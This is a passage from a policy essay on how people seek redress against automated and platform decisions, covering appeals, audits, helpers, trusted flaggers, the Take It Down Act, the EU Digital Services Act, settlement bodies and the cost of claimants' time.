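The essay's remedy is a right to a well-designed system, enforced by auditors or an ombudsman. Auditors do not rely on complaints, so their findings are not skewed when people give up. If they checked a random 500 of the agency's 10,000 decisions, they would expect to find about 50 errors and could estimate that 10% of all decisions were wrong. They would not know who the other 950 or so people with wrong decisions were, and the man would still have no money for his rent. He needs an appeal to correct his own case as well as an audit to correct the system.

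### Designing the gap smaller

Some appeal systems correct errors without requiring more from the claimant. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own refusal on appeal must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and Affordable Care Act marketplace plans have no automatic medical review of this kind. Large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplaces, according to KFF. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. The three markets also differ in their patients and services, so outside review is only one possible cause of the gap in reversal rates.

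Automatic referral requires no form, so it cannot favour people who are good at filling in forms. But it does nothing for the 885 in 1,000 who never make the first appeal. They need somebody to help them start, and the counts do not show who gets that help, because insurers record doctors' and patients' appeals together. A patient's chances may depend on whether her clinic has staff to write to insurers.

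Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied that help directly. They interviewed people seeking land and housing support in a largely rural district on the edge of Chennai, India, and people seeking affordable housing in cities around Boston in the United States. They also interviewed the charity workers, case managers and lawyers who assisted these applicants, and the officials who ran the programmes. Neither place used algorithms to make these decisions, but governments and development agencies are building them for housing, and the researchers wanted to understand the existing inequalities before software reproduced them.

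In both countries, people met serious barriers to following up or disputing a decision. They needed clear, usable information about the decision, but that was not enough. Other people's help made challenges possible. This help came mostly from charity workers, lawyers and community members, and sometimes from officials themselves, throughout the application and not only after a refusal. This finding goes further than the evidence on notices and forms, because it suggests that many people would be unable to act on even an ideal letter.

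Other research that Karusala and colleagues review helps explain why. Digital complaint systems in poorer countries tend to be opaque and one-way, and they improve services only where frontline staff have the power to act. The way a social worker words a letter can make a decision easier or harder to dispute. In studies of vulnerable people subject to AI decisions on loans, jobs and medical care, respondents were more likely to defer to the technology or feel indebted than to feel unjustly treated, and people who feel grateful just to be considered are unlikely to appeal.

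Karusala and colleagues describe the helpers' work as "accompaniment", a term they take from Paul Farmer, a physician and anthropologist who worked in Haiti and the United States. For Farmer it meant continuous medical care along with solidarity and practical support, such as money, for a patient's circumstances. The helper learns from the person instead of presuming to know best, and continues until that person decides the task is finished.

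A charity that sends the woman with the deepfake a template letter has given her information. Someone who accompanied her would open the page so that she did not have to, send the requests, and keep looking for copies for as long as she was worried, even after the platform had deleted the post and closed its file. Karusala and colleagues want the organisations that make decisions to take on some of this work too, by doing more to prevent refusals and to help people contest them.

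The interviews don't measure how many more people win when somebody helps them. The better evidence on how much help matters is still the American food assistance research, in which helping people apply worked much better than informing them. Help also has to reach the people with the least. In the example, if helpers raised the number of appeals by poor people from 20 to 80, each group would win 64 and the gap would close. But 872 errors would still stand, so equal access to appeals would not by itself remedy most of the harm.

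### Who pays the helpers

Open-ended work is expensive and hard to fund by the case. A funder can count letters sent, but work based on Farmer's idea is hard to measure that way, because the helper may spend most of the time on calls that lead nowhere.

Lawyers solve only part of the problem. The man's missing benefits may amount to less than a lawyer's fee, and the woman wants an image removed, which brings in no money to pay a lawyer. Lawyers can spread their costs by suing for many people at once, as they have against UnitedHealth, but the Lokken family had paid for the care long before any court would decide whether the insurer owed it.

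Charities fill some of the gap, and European law gives a few of them special status. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, national regulators can accredit expert organisations as "trusted flaggers". Platforms must handle their reports of illegal content before ordinary users' reports. A woman who goes to one could hand over the reporting and get a faster answer. Among other conditions, a flagger must be competent and independent of the platforms, and it must publish a report every year. Regulators can suspend or remove a flagger's status if its reports are inaccurate or poorly supported.

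For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed eight people from seven of these organisations in late 2025, when regulators had accredited 46 across the EU. They complained that accreditation had increased their workload but not their resources. One organisation spent six to seven months and more than 200 hours on its application, answering questions and supplying financial records and proof of its legal and language skills. It could have handled 600 takedown requests in those hours, at 20 minutes each.

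The interviewees also said that platforms obstructed or fragmented their work and often had different priorities. The researchers did not interview platforms or regulators, so these complaints give one side of a working relationship that was about a year old. The sample was also limited to organisations that replied to a single email. But nobody disputed the themes at a follow-up workshop for the flaggers, and the lack of money does not depend on interpretation.

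The arrangement shifts work from the claimant to a charity. The platform, which profits from the service where the harm occurred, gets expert reports that someone else has already checked and paid for. If direct payment from platforms would threaten the flaggers' independence, a regulator could charge platforms a fee and distribute the money to the flaggers.

Funding would also affect who gets help. A flagger has reason to prefer clear cases if weak reports could cost it its status, and quick ones if it has no spare staff. A woman with a confusing story, few records and an image in a private group could be last in line at both the charity and the platform. Each flagger is accredited only for particular kinds of illegal content, so she would first have to find one that covers her kind of case.

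### Letting a language model write the complaint

Software may be able to do part of the helper's job at almost no cost. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* describes a chatbot for survivors of image-based sexual abuse, built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It asks short questions, in the language the survivor chooses, about where she is, when and where the abuse happened, when she discovered it and whether she can still reach the material. It then drafts a report she can send to the platform and the police, leaving blanks for her personal details so she doesn't have to give them to the chatbot.

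Three experts tried the chatbot, two with experience in the courts and one a police officer with 30 years' service. They rated the information it gathered, its instructions and how useful its text would be to a platform. All nine ratings were favourable, and seven were the highest available. Their comments were less favourable than their scores. The officer liked how quickly the chatbot produced a usable first draft but doubted that platforms would engage, and another expert thought the advice on what to do next was poor. No survivor tested the chatbot, and nobody sent a report to a platform to see how it would respond.

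The sample report in the paper has faults that a claimant might not notice. It lacks a link to the image and a clear statement that the claimant did not consent, so a platform covered by the Take It Down Act could treat it as invalid and never start the 48-hour removal period. It also tells a survivor in Germany to call the police on 112, which is the number for fire and ambulance services. The police number is 110. Newer models are far more capable, and a few more questions would fix the first fault. But an inexperienced person has little reason to check a confidently worded, well-formatted draft.

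An experiment with 450 people tested what happens when an AI assistant gives wrong advice to people reporting illegal content. The Digital Services Act requires people who report such content to explain why it is illegal, which most cannot easily do. For *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built a copy of a platform's reporting screen and showed each participant 12 posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law. Participants had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post broke and give reasons. Some had no help, while others had an AI assistant that either suggested one provision with a short justification or set out arguments for and against several. The researchers planted a mistake in the assistant's advice on one of the two illegal posts.

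When the advice was wrong, people who had seen arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than those who had seen one suggestion, and made less serious mistakes. The single suggestion made people faster when it was correct, but it did not improve their written reasons compared with having no help, and it could make those reasons worse. This matters to people reporting abuse because the legal ground they choose can decide the result. X, for example, removed images reported for copyright infringement but ignored those reported as non-consensual nudity.

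The participants had no stake in the posts they judged, which were about topics such as hate speech and drug sales. A victim knows more about her own case than any assistant, so she might catch the kind of errors the participants missed. But she may also be exhausted and accept the first suggestion. An assistant for claimants should therefore set out the options and ask her to choose, although this takes more of her time, and saving time is one reason to use an assistant.

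### If organisations automate their replies

AI assistants make claims easier to draft, which will probably bring in more of them, including weak ones. Suppose all 1,000 wronged people in the earlier example appeal with an assistant's help, as do 1,000 people whose refusals were correct. The agency's appeals rise from 100 to 2,000. If staff review costs $50 per appeal, the total rises from $5,000 to $100,000. The agency could repair the software that produces the errors, or it could buy another program to screen the appeals for a dollar each.

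Screening need not be bad for claimants. A program that compared the man's two earnings records could settle his appeal in a minute. In 2025 insurers typically answered prior authorization requests in about a day, and KFF thinks AI and electronic systems probably account for part of that speed. But a program that looks for reasons to reject might fail someone who wrote her own appeal in plain words, because she left out a phrase that every assisted appeal contains. The agency might also respond to the volume of appeals by demanding a phone call or notarised documents, which would restore the work that the assistant had saved and again favour people with time and money.

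Nobody has yet tested how organisations react to large numbers of AI-written claims, so what follows is a prediction. Some effects could be good, such as a stronger incentive to fix faulty software. An agency has little financial reason to do so if it can count on nine in ten wronged people staying silent. It has a much stronger reason if it expects most of them to appeal, provided that correcting the errors costs no more than screening out the appeals.

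## When friction is justified: false reports and wrongful removal

An agency that receives 2,000 appeals instead of 100 will look for ways to reduce them. A platform with a one-minute reporting form has the same problem, because some people will report posts they merely dislike. Some friction in a redress process is therefore reasonable, but it is easy to confuse with friction that only wears claimants out.

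### The case for checks

Some people make false reports by mistake, because they take a consensual photograph for a leaked one, confuse two women, or misunderstand the law. Others make them deliberately. For example, a jealous former partner can report pictures that a woman chose to publish, or an organised group can report an activist's posts until a platform removes them. Branum (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, warns that abusive requests endanger lawful sexual expression and the Act's credibility as a response to intimate image abuse. Victims therefore have an interest in keeping false reports out.

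Identity checks can protect the person in the picture. Under the Take It Down Act, only that person or her agent can request removal, but if a platform checked nothing, a stranger could impersonate her and get pictures she earns her living from deleted. A platform that sends progress updates to whoever filed the request could also reveal to a stalker where her images are.

Reviewers' time is limited too. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 cases in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 the year before. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026) attributes part of the rise to AI tools that recommend the Ombudsman to people looking for help. If staff numbers don't rise as fast as complaints, people with valid claims wait longer.

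### Checks that sort and checks that tire

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports, 600 valid and 400 false. It asks each person for a link, a working email address and a signed sentence saying that the image is not consensual. Of the people with valid reports, 590 comply. Half of those with false reports give up, because they have no such image to link to or do not want to sign a false statement. The platform now has 790 reports, of which about 75% are valid.

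If the platform instead demands an account, a phone call during office hours and a legal argument, half of the people with valid reports and half of those with false ones might drop out. The platform then has half as many reports to review, but still only 60% of them are valid, and 300 people with valid reports have lost their remedy. The result could be even worse, because an organised group can share the tasks or automate them, while a frightened person usually works alone. If 200 valid and 300 false reports got through, the valid share would fall to 40%.

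This suggests that a check is justified if it stops a much larger share of false claims than of valid ones and the organisation could not get the same information itself. A platform can measure the two shares by letting a random sample of reports skip the check and reviewing them carefully. The verdicts below are judgements made without such measurements.

| Check | Who finds it hard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
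| Signed statement about consent | People unwilling to lie in writing | Sorts |
| Email address the claimant must confirm | People filing hundreds of reports under invented names | Sorts |
| Identity document | Impersonators, but also victims afraid of exposure | Sorts at a high price, so best kept for doubtful cases |
| Explanation of which law the content breaks | Anyone who is not a lawyer | Tires |
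| Compulsory account | Anyone who does not use the service | Tires |
| Long series of menus | Anyone in distress or short of time | Tires |

Branum criticises several of the tiring checks, including compulsory accounts, which can force victims to hand over sensitive personal data where the platform also verifies age. The European Commission found other tiring checks at Meta. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026), people needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the form for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram, had to supply a legal explanation, and were urged to consult a lawyer first.

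On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's promise to put the form within two clicks, fill in known details for signed-in users, replace the legal explanation with common categories, and remove the prompts. *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the commitments are legally binding and that Meta has four months to carry them out. The old design did not protect people against false reports either. In its preliminary findings, the Commission said people who appealed Meta's decisions could not explain why or send evidence. Meta will now give them a text box and let them attach three files.

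### What critics say about the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act requires little proof for a removal request, and its critics think it should require more. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published the day the removal rules took effect, explains their objections. The Act gives platforms only 48 hours to comply and has no penalty for requests made in bad faith. It protects platforms that take down lawful material, while the FTC can punish those that leave unlawful material up. It also doesn't require platforms to let people appeal when their posts are removed. Techdirt expects platforms to "remove first, ask questions never".

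Techdirt is particularly worried about posts by queer and transgender people and sex workers, because it considers the FTC's leadership hostile to them. It also notes that President Trump has vowed to use the Act against unflattering speech about himself. The Act covers only intimate images, so a request to delete a critical article would be invalid. But a platform might not look closely enough to notice if it is hurried and has nothing to lose from over-removal, which means taking down lawful content because of a mistaken or malicious report.

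American copyright law has safeguards that the Act lacks. The victim of a knowingly false copyright claim can sue for damages. Someone whose post has been removed can also send a counter-notice, and the platform will generally restore the post within about three weeks unless the copyright owner goes to court.

Advocates for survivors can reply that an abuser could file a false counter-notice, and the woman in the image would then have to sue him to keep it down. They can also point out that before the law set a deadline, X ignored every report that researchers made under its nudity policy.

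Techdirt accepts part of this reply. It acknowledges that victims fear anyone who looks them up will find the images, which could cost them jobs and relationships, and that reliable removal could ease this fear. Techdirt also concedes that sending the requests is a heavy burden on victims, though it may be the only way for a platform to know that an image is not consensual pornography.

The critics' strongest objection is the lack of an appeal, which Congress could add without hurting survivors. The image could stay down during the review, and the poster would not have to be told who complained. A penalty for false requests is riskier, because victims who fear punishment for a mistake will hold back details, as the woman whom Discord banned did, or will not report at all. Any penalty should therefore apply only to deliberate lies.

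### The second group of claimants

When a platform removes a lawful post, the person who posted it becomes a claimant too. She has to notice the removal, find out which rule the platform thinks she broke, and persuade the platform that it made a mistake. If she sells her work or advertises online, she loses income while she waits. She may also feel humiliated, particularly if the platform has in effect accused her of publishing someone's intimate images.

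Facebook removed a picture by a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. In December 2025 the photographer disputed the removal through Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body that reviews platforms' decisions for people in the EU. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records that the body recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and that Meta did so in March 2026. By then the picture had been down for about three months.

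People who lose whole accounts find it harder to win. By March 2026 the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but had been able to review fewer than 150. It asks for the last post that led to the suspension, and platforms rarely provide it, sometimes saying they cannot find it. The man with the mismatched earnings has the same difficulty because the other side holds the evidence he needs.

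The second group may be very large. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the figures that eight platforms gave the EU for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 96% for its automated moderation, meaning 4% of what its software flagged broke no rule. It also reported taking about 172 million actions on its own initiative under its own terms. If 4% of those were mistaken, Facebook made about 6.9 million wrong decisions in six months. The true number could be much lower, because some of the actions did not depend on software alone. But the Appeals Centre reviewed only 341 removals by Facebook in a year.

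### When to hide first and check afterwards

When a platform receives a report, it does not yet know whether the report is valid. It can leave the content up while it checks, or hide the content until the check is finished, which is called presumptive removal. Harlan and colleagues recommend presumptive removal for NCII.

The choice depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the report is valid, *D* the harm of wrongly hiding lawful content during the check, and *U* the harm of wrongly leaving unlawful content up for the same time. Hiding does harm only if the report is false, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × D. Leaving the content up does harm only if the report is valid, so its expected harm is p × U. Hiding is better when p × U is larger than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

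p > D / (D + U)

If U is nine times D, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A report with a 20% chance of being valid is then worth acting on, since hiding the image has an expected harm of 0.8D and leaving it up has an expected harm of 1.8D.

For a sexual image of a private person, the ratio is plausibly large. Removing the image because of a false report deprives the poster of it for a day or two, while leaving it up after a valid report lets strangers make copies that nobody can recall. Reddit acted on about half of its NCII reports in early 2025. If only those were valid, a new report's chance of being valid would still be about five times the threshold.

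The ratio changes with the content. The figures below are illustrative.

| Reported content | Assumed harms | Hide first if the chance of validity exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a private person | U = 9D | 10% |
| Adult performer's post, on which her income depends | U = 3D | 25% |
| Video of an election candidate that may be fake, days before the vote | U = D | 50% |
| Satire or criticism of an officeholder | D = 4U | 80% |

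The rule assumes that the check happens. If a platform hides a picture and never reviews it, D keeps growing. In the first row, a ninefold increase in D would raise the threshold from 10% to 50%. A platform that hides content first therefore needs a deadline for the review, and it should restore the content if it has found nothing wrong by then.

The rule also depends on the platform counting harm to other people, but a company may count only its own costs. With a 1% chance of the FTC's $53,088 penalty, leaving up a validly reported image costs the company about $531 on average. If a wrongful removal costs it $5 in lost advertising and customer service, the threshold is about 1%, and the company will delete almost anything reported. Without any penalty, the threshold is 100%, and the company will delete nothing, much as X did in 2024. If appeals and compensation raised the cost of a wrongful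 removal to $100, the threshold would be about 16%, close to the one that suits victims and posters.

### Coordinated reports and political speech

Attackers can exploit a policy of hiding reported posts before reviewing them. Suppose the platform in the earlier example hides every post reported as NCII because 600 of its 1,000 reports, or 60%, are valid. Political activists notice this and send 9,000 false reports against their opponents. Now only 600 of 10,000 reports are valid, or 6%, which is below the 10% threshold for hiding posts. If the platform applies one validity rate to all reports, it must stop hiding posts before review, and the activists will have harmed victims of real deepfakes as well as their opponents.

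The remedy is to estimate *p* separately for different kinds of report, using information that requires no extra effort from the claimant. Software can check whether the reported post contains a sexual image. If it recognises 98% of the valid cases and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones, it passes 588 valid reports and 470 false ones, and the valid share rises to 56%. The platform can hide those posts at once and leave the others up until a person has reviewed them. The software misses 12 valid reports, which have to wait for that review, so the reports it rejects should go to the front of the queue.

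The software cannot protect an adult performer, because her lawful posts do contain sexual images. Fifty reports against her coordinated in a group chat provide little more evidence than one, and a platform that treats them as independent will overestimate *p*. It would do better to check whether the person reporting claims to be in the picture, and whether the performer has already shown that the account is hers.

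The law on political speech is less settled and the harms are closer in size, so there is usually less reason to hide a post before checking it. The Appeals Centre's decisions give rough values of *p* for posts that platforms had left up after a report. In the year to March 2026, it disagreed with the platform in 70% of hate speech cases and 31% of misinformation cases. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and a platform should hide reported hate speech during a check but not reported misinformation. At the 80% threshold for criticism of an officeholder, it should hide neither. These values come only from disputed cases, so they may not fit ordinary reports.

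Timing also matters more in politics. If a platform hides a true video of a candidate for the last two days of a campaign, the video is of little use to voters afterwards, just as a deepfake does most of its harm before the platform removes it. A platform can partly avoid choosing between these harms by leaving a disputed political video up with a warning, but a warning does not help the woman in a sexual deepfake.

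### What Europe gives both sides

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) tries to remove illegal content without encouraging platforms to delete lawful posts. Its rules are, as Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, explain, cautiously worded and combined with safeguards against arbitrary removal. Unlike the Take It Down Act, it gives procedural rights to the person who reports and the person who posts, in four steps:

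1. Anyone can send a notice about illegal content, and the platform has to tell that person what it decided.
2. If the platform removes or restricts a post, it must give the poster a statement of reasons.
3. Either person can use the platform's free internal complaints system for at least six months, and the platform may not leave these decisions to software alone.
4. Either person can ask a certified out-of-court settlement body for an independent review, and can still go to court.

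The DSA also guards against false reports. After a warning, a platform must temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send obviously unfounded ones. This stops habitual abuse without punishing a victim who makes one mistake.

Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints and settlement, so a woman whose deepfake is on a small site may be able to send a notice but have no appeal. It is also unclear whether the duty to accept notices covers chatbots. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. But that duty applies to services that host other people's content, and Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the DSA does not settle whether search engines count as hosts. A person whom ChatGPT falsely calls a murderer may therefore gain nothing from these four steps.

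Settlement bodies have up to 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, and neither side has to accept the decision, according to guidance from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (*How can I dispute a platform decision?*). The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026 and has since cut about two weeks from that. This wait may be tolerable for the photographer, but not for the woman whose image is spreading. The centre also judges only whether platforms followed their own policies. A newer body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), has decided disputes about illegal content, including deepfakes, since September.

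### Who wins, and what happens next

Demand for appeals is growing quickly. Appeals Centre Europe has received more than 65,000 disputes since it opened in November 2024, including 43,000 between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Where its staff could see the content, they overturned 74% of the platforms' decisions, up from 59% in the previous report, which covers an overlapping year.

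In that earlier report, reviewers overturned 52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave it up, so platforms often made both kinds of mistake in disputed cases. For adult nudity and sexual activity, reviewers overturned 48% of 229 removals. Part of the later rise may come from fraud, which became the largest category. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* (2026) gives an 86% overturn rate for more than 1,000 posts that platforms had left up.

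These rates leave out default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour when a platform does not supply the content. Default decisions made up 72% of about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. Counting them as wins would give a reversal rate of 88%, although nobody had looked at the posts in those cases. In the newer period, the centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two.

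Winning does not guarantee a remedy either. By August 2025 Meta had implemented about half of the rulings against it to which it had responded, roughly 100 cases, RTÉ reported. In a later set of more than 1,000 reviewed disputes from campaign groups, the centre knew of only a handful of decisions that platforms had implemented. Weeks after the centre ruled against it, TikTok had still not removed a video that used AI to fake a newsreader's words about the war in Ukraine. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, funded by the European Commission, lists implementation among five problems, along with eligibility, sharing case information, telling users about the service, and fees.

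### Should an appeal cost five euros?

Refundable fees are a good test of whether friction might separate strong claims from weak ones. The Appeals Centre planned to charge users €5, refundable if they won, and platforms €95 per case. Its chief executive said the charge would stop people "gaming or abusing" the system, as NTD's *European Body Set Up to Resolve Disputes With TikTok, YouTube, and Facebook* reported in 2024. A person with a 74% chance of winning would lose €1.30 on average, and one with a 10% chance would lose €4.50, so the fee would mostly discourage weak claims.

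There is some experimental support for friction in appeals. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated content moderation and added an outside appeal. Complainants paid a substantial fee, platforms refunded it and paid for the review only if they lost, and the ruling was binding. Under these terms, the appeal made the players acting as platforms more accurate.

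Europe adopted little of this. The rulings are not binding. The eleven settlement bodies that Sullivan and colleagues counted are all free to users, while platforms pay whether they win or lose. Because users choose the body, one that charges a fee loses cases to the others. The Appeals Centre never collected its €5 fee, Italy's body dropped a €10 fee, and Hungary abolished one of about €10 in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues think the system now rewards quantity over quality. They work with a group of platforms, which would save money if there were fewer disputes.

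The case numbers only partly support them. Nearly half of the 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 were ineligible or incomplete, which is a drawback of free access. But the overturn rate rose as volume grew, whereas an influx of hopeless claims would have lowered it. A clearer questionnaire could catch ineligible disputes without charging anyone. The more promising part of the experiment is making platforms pay only when they lose, because it rewards accurate decisions. Impress Dispute Resolutions already charges platforms this way.

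A small fee might be reasonable for a company or campaign group that files hundreds of disputes about other people's posts. It would be wrong to charge for a first report of an intimate image, because paying by card would identify the victim and any delay would give strangers more time to copy the picture.

### Counts that do not match

Setting these thresholds well requires reliable figures on how many reports platforms receive, how many they act on and how many of those decisions they later reverse. The DSA requires large platforms to publish such information both as individual statements of reasons in a public database and as totals in regular reports, which have had to follow a common template since July 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources for eight platforms, using 630 million statements from the second half of 2025.

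The database and each platform's report should in principle agree on the number of actions that followed people's notices of illegal content. Instagram's figures were close, with 81,599 in the database and 89,275 in its report. YouTube had 210,933 in the database and 418,761 in its report, while LinkedIn had 24,570 in the database and 484 in its report. X reported 388,095 actions but entered none in the database. Snapchat had 1,755,538 in the database, almost 600 times the 2,961 in its report.

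The comparison doesn't show which figure is right, and companies may have interpreted the categories differently. Techdirt wants American platforms to publish how many Take It Down requests they receive, reject and reverse. Europe's experience suggests that if Congress required this, it would also have to define what counts as a request and have somebody check the totals. Otherwise, a regulator estimating over-removal at Snapchat could start from either 1.8 million actions or 3,000.

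## What accountable redress would require

A regulator that does not know whether Snapchat acted on 3,000 reports or 1.8 million cannot judge how well the company handles them. Such judgement is part of accountability as scholars of public administration, following the Dutch academic Mark Bovens, usually define it. An organisation is accountable when it has to explain and justify its conduct to an outside body, that body can question the explanation and judge the conduct, and the organisation can face consequences. A company that explains itself in a published apology isn't accountable if nobody with power over it can reject the explanation.

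A complaint form alone meets none of these conditions, though other routes come closer. It lets the claimant describe the harm, but the organisation answers to nobody, judges its own conduct and loses nothing by ignoring the complaint. In 2024, X had a form for reporting intimate images but removed none of the 25 that researchers reported through it.

| Route | Outside body | What can happen to the organisation | What the claimant gets |
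|---|---|---|---|
| A platform's own form | None | Nothing, unless a law adds a penalty | Removal, if the platform agrees |
| Complaint to the FTC under the Take It Down Act | The FTC | An investigation and civil penalties | Nothing directly |
| European settlement body | Independent reviewers | A ruling that it may ignore | A remedy, if the platform complies |
| Robodebt class actions | The Federal Court of Australia | Refunds and compensation | Money, in some cases not until 2028 |

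Of these bodies, only the Australian court could give claimants a decision and also enforce it.

### What usually follows an AI incident

Most recorded incidents never reach a remedy. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository that volunteers maintain from news articles and similar sources. They read a sample of 200 to identify the kinds of response that occur, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for those responses in every incident recorded before December 2024.

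| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, criminal charge, dismissal or similar penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

AI companies paid the compensation in 53 of the 65 cases, or 5% of all incidents. The sums ranged from the €3,800 that a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur over autocomplete suggestions to multimillion-dollar settlements. Statements were about ten times as common as payments by AI companies, and many statements denied fault. Some remedy followed 15% of incidents, which in this study appears to mean a penalty or compensation. That figure seems to exclude takedowns, so it understates how often a harm at least stopped.

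The counts are rough. When Xiao and colleagues checked the model against human coders on 200 incidents, it identified the type of response correctly 87% of the time, which is good enough for common responses but poor for rare ones. If it wrongly recorded compensation in 2% of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 65 compensation cases would be false. The count probably also misses some payments, because private settlements do not reach the press and some lawsuits were still open. Some incidents had no identifiable victim to pay. But even if the true number of payments were twice as high, nearly nine in ten incidents would have ended without one.

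### Finding everyone with the same problem

A claimant has to recognise the harm, choose a route, collect evidence, and decide whether to accept or challenge the result. These steps overlap, since late evidence can show that she chose the wrong route. The most effective way to reduce the work is to have the responsible organisation do it for people who never complain.

Suppose a single software fault gives 50 people a wrong decision. In the earlier example, 10% of wronged people appealed and 80% of those won, so each person has an 8% chance of a correction, and on average four of the 50 get one. The chance that at least one of them wins is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98%. If the agency had to search for the same fault in other decisions after every successful appeal, one win would correct all 50. The other 49 people would have no learning or compliance costs and would not have to prove anything.

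The duty works less well for rare faults. If a fault affects only five people, the chance that any of them wins is about 34%, so random audits would still have to find many of these faults. The calculation assumes that people appeal independently, which is optimistic when a fault mainly affects people who rarely appeal, such as those with little money or incomplete records.

In 2020, Finland's National Bureau of Investigation used the facial recognition service Clearview AI, without proper privacy safeguards, to identify possible victims of child sexual abuse. The country's data protection ombudsman ordered the police to inform the people affected and to seek the erasure of their data. This meant those people did not have to discover the search themselves, which they could hardly have done.

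The organisation can search only its own records, which rarely identify people defamed by a chatbot or shown in a deepfake. In those cases, someone who has seen the harm still has to make the first report.

### One report and a deadline

A claimant who does have to report should have to do so only once. A shared report removes most of the compliance burden created by companies' separate processes. South Korea moved in this direction when its government decided to put its support agencies for victims of digital sex crimes under one telephone number, 1366, as Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes, Government Also Supports Deletion of Victims' Personal Information* (2025) reported. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and that victims should have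 to report an image only once. That would be more generous than the Take It Down Act, which leaves victims to contact each platform separately.

Legal requirements differ between countries, which makes a shared report harder to design. An American platform needs a signature and a statement of good faith, while a European one may want an explanation of why the content is illegal. A common form that combined every country's questions would be longer than any of the forms it replaced. A better form would collect the location of the image, contact details and a signed sentence about consent, and leave the receiving organisation to work out which law applies.

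Li and colleagues' interviewees complained most about the distress of waiting without an answer. Deadlines and case tracking reduce that distress and spare claimants from filing the same report again.

A deadline needs a consequence for missing it, or the organisation can ignore it, as platforms can ignore the rulings of Europe's settlement bodies. A short deadline can also lead to careless decisions, so the person seeking redress needs an appeal that continues after the deadline.

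### Someone else to decide

Independent review spares people the strain of asking an organisation to admit its own mistake, and it makes the organisation answer to someone else. The relatively high reversal rate in Medicare Advantage is some evidence that insurers consider appeals more carefully when an outside reviewer will check them.

People want more than an outside decision. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Participants imagined being flagged by a risk-scoring system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed. The system would estimate the chance that a reported property was being let illegally. Participants discussed what they would contest, how, and what information they would need.

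Participants wanted help making sense of the decision, support while contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. Many of these needs involve conversation. Participants were willing to talk to officials and outside parties about what the information meant, and they looked for support from both the city and other people in the same position. A letter with a perfect explanation and a link to an appeal form would meet few of these needs.

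Some people may also want to contest more than their own result, such as the data source or the decision to automate at all. An appeal that can only confirm or reverse one outcome does not allow this. The man with the mismatched earnings could win his money back and still have no way to argue that the agency should stop treating a mismatch as proof.

Nobody in the study was contesting a real fine, and people with a home to let are probably better off than most benefits claimants. The interviews record what people ask for, but not whether they would still choose the more sociable process if it took three weeks longer. Yurrita and colleagues also cite research suggesting that being able to contest decisions does not always make people see the system as more legitimate or feel that they have a voice. High ratings would be weak evidence of a good process anyway, because people might rate a courteous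 reviewer highly even if that reviewer upheld every refusal. Evaluators should therefore compare review processes on the errors they correct as well as on how fair people find them.

### Paying for the time

International human rights law recognises five forms of remedy: restoring the person's earlier position, compensation, rehabilitation, acknowledgement such as an apology, and guarantees that the harm won't happen again. When Britain withdrew its algorithm's A-level grades in 2020, it formally restored students' positions but did not make up for their distress or the opportunities they had lost in the meantime. The time a claimant spends seeking redress is a similar loss, and organisations rarely compensate for it.

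In the earlier example of the company that overcharged its customers, a difficult claims process saved it $150,000 compared with a simple one. Suppose the company had to pay successful claimants $20 for each hour they spent. The simple process, at one hour each for 500 valid claims, would cost an extra $10,000. The difficult one, at six hours each for the 200 valid claimants who persist, would cost an extra $24,000. The company would still save $136,000 with the difficult process.

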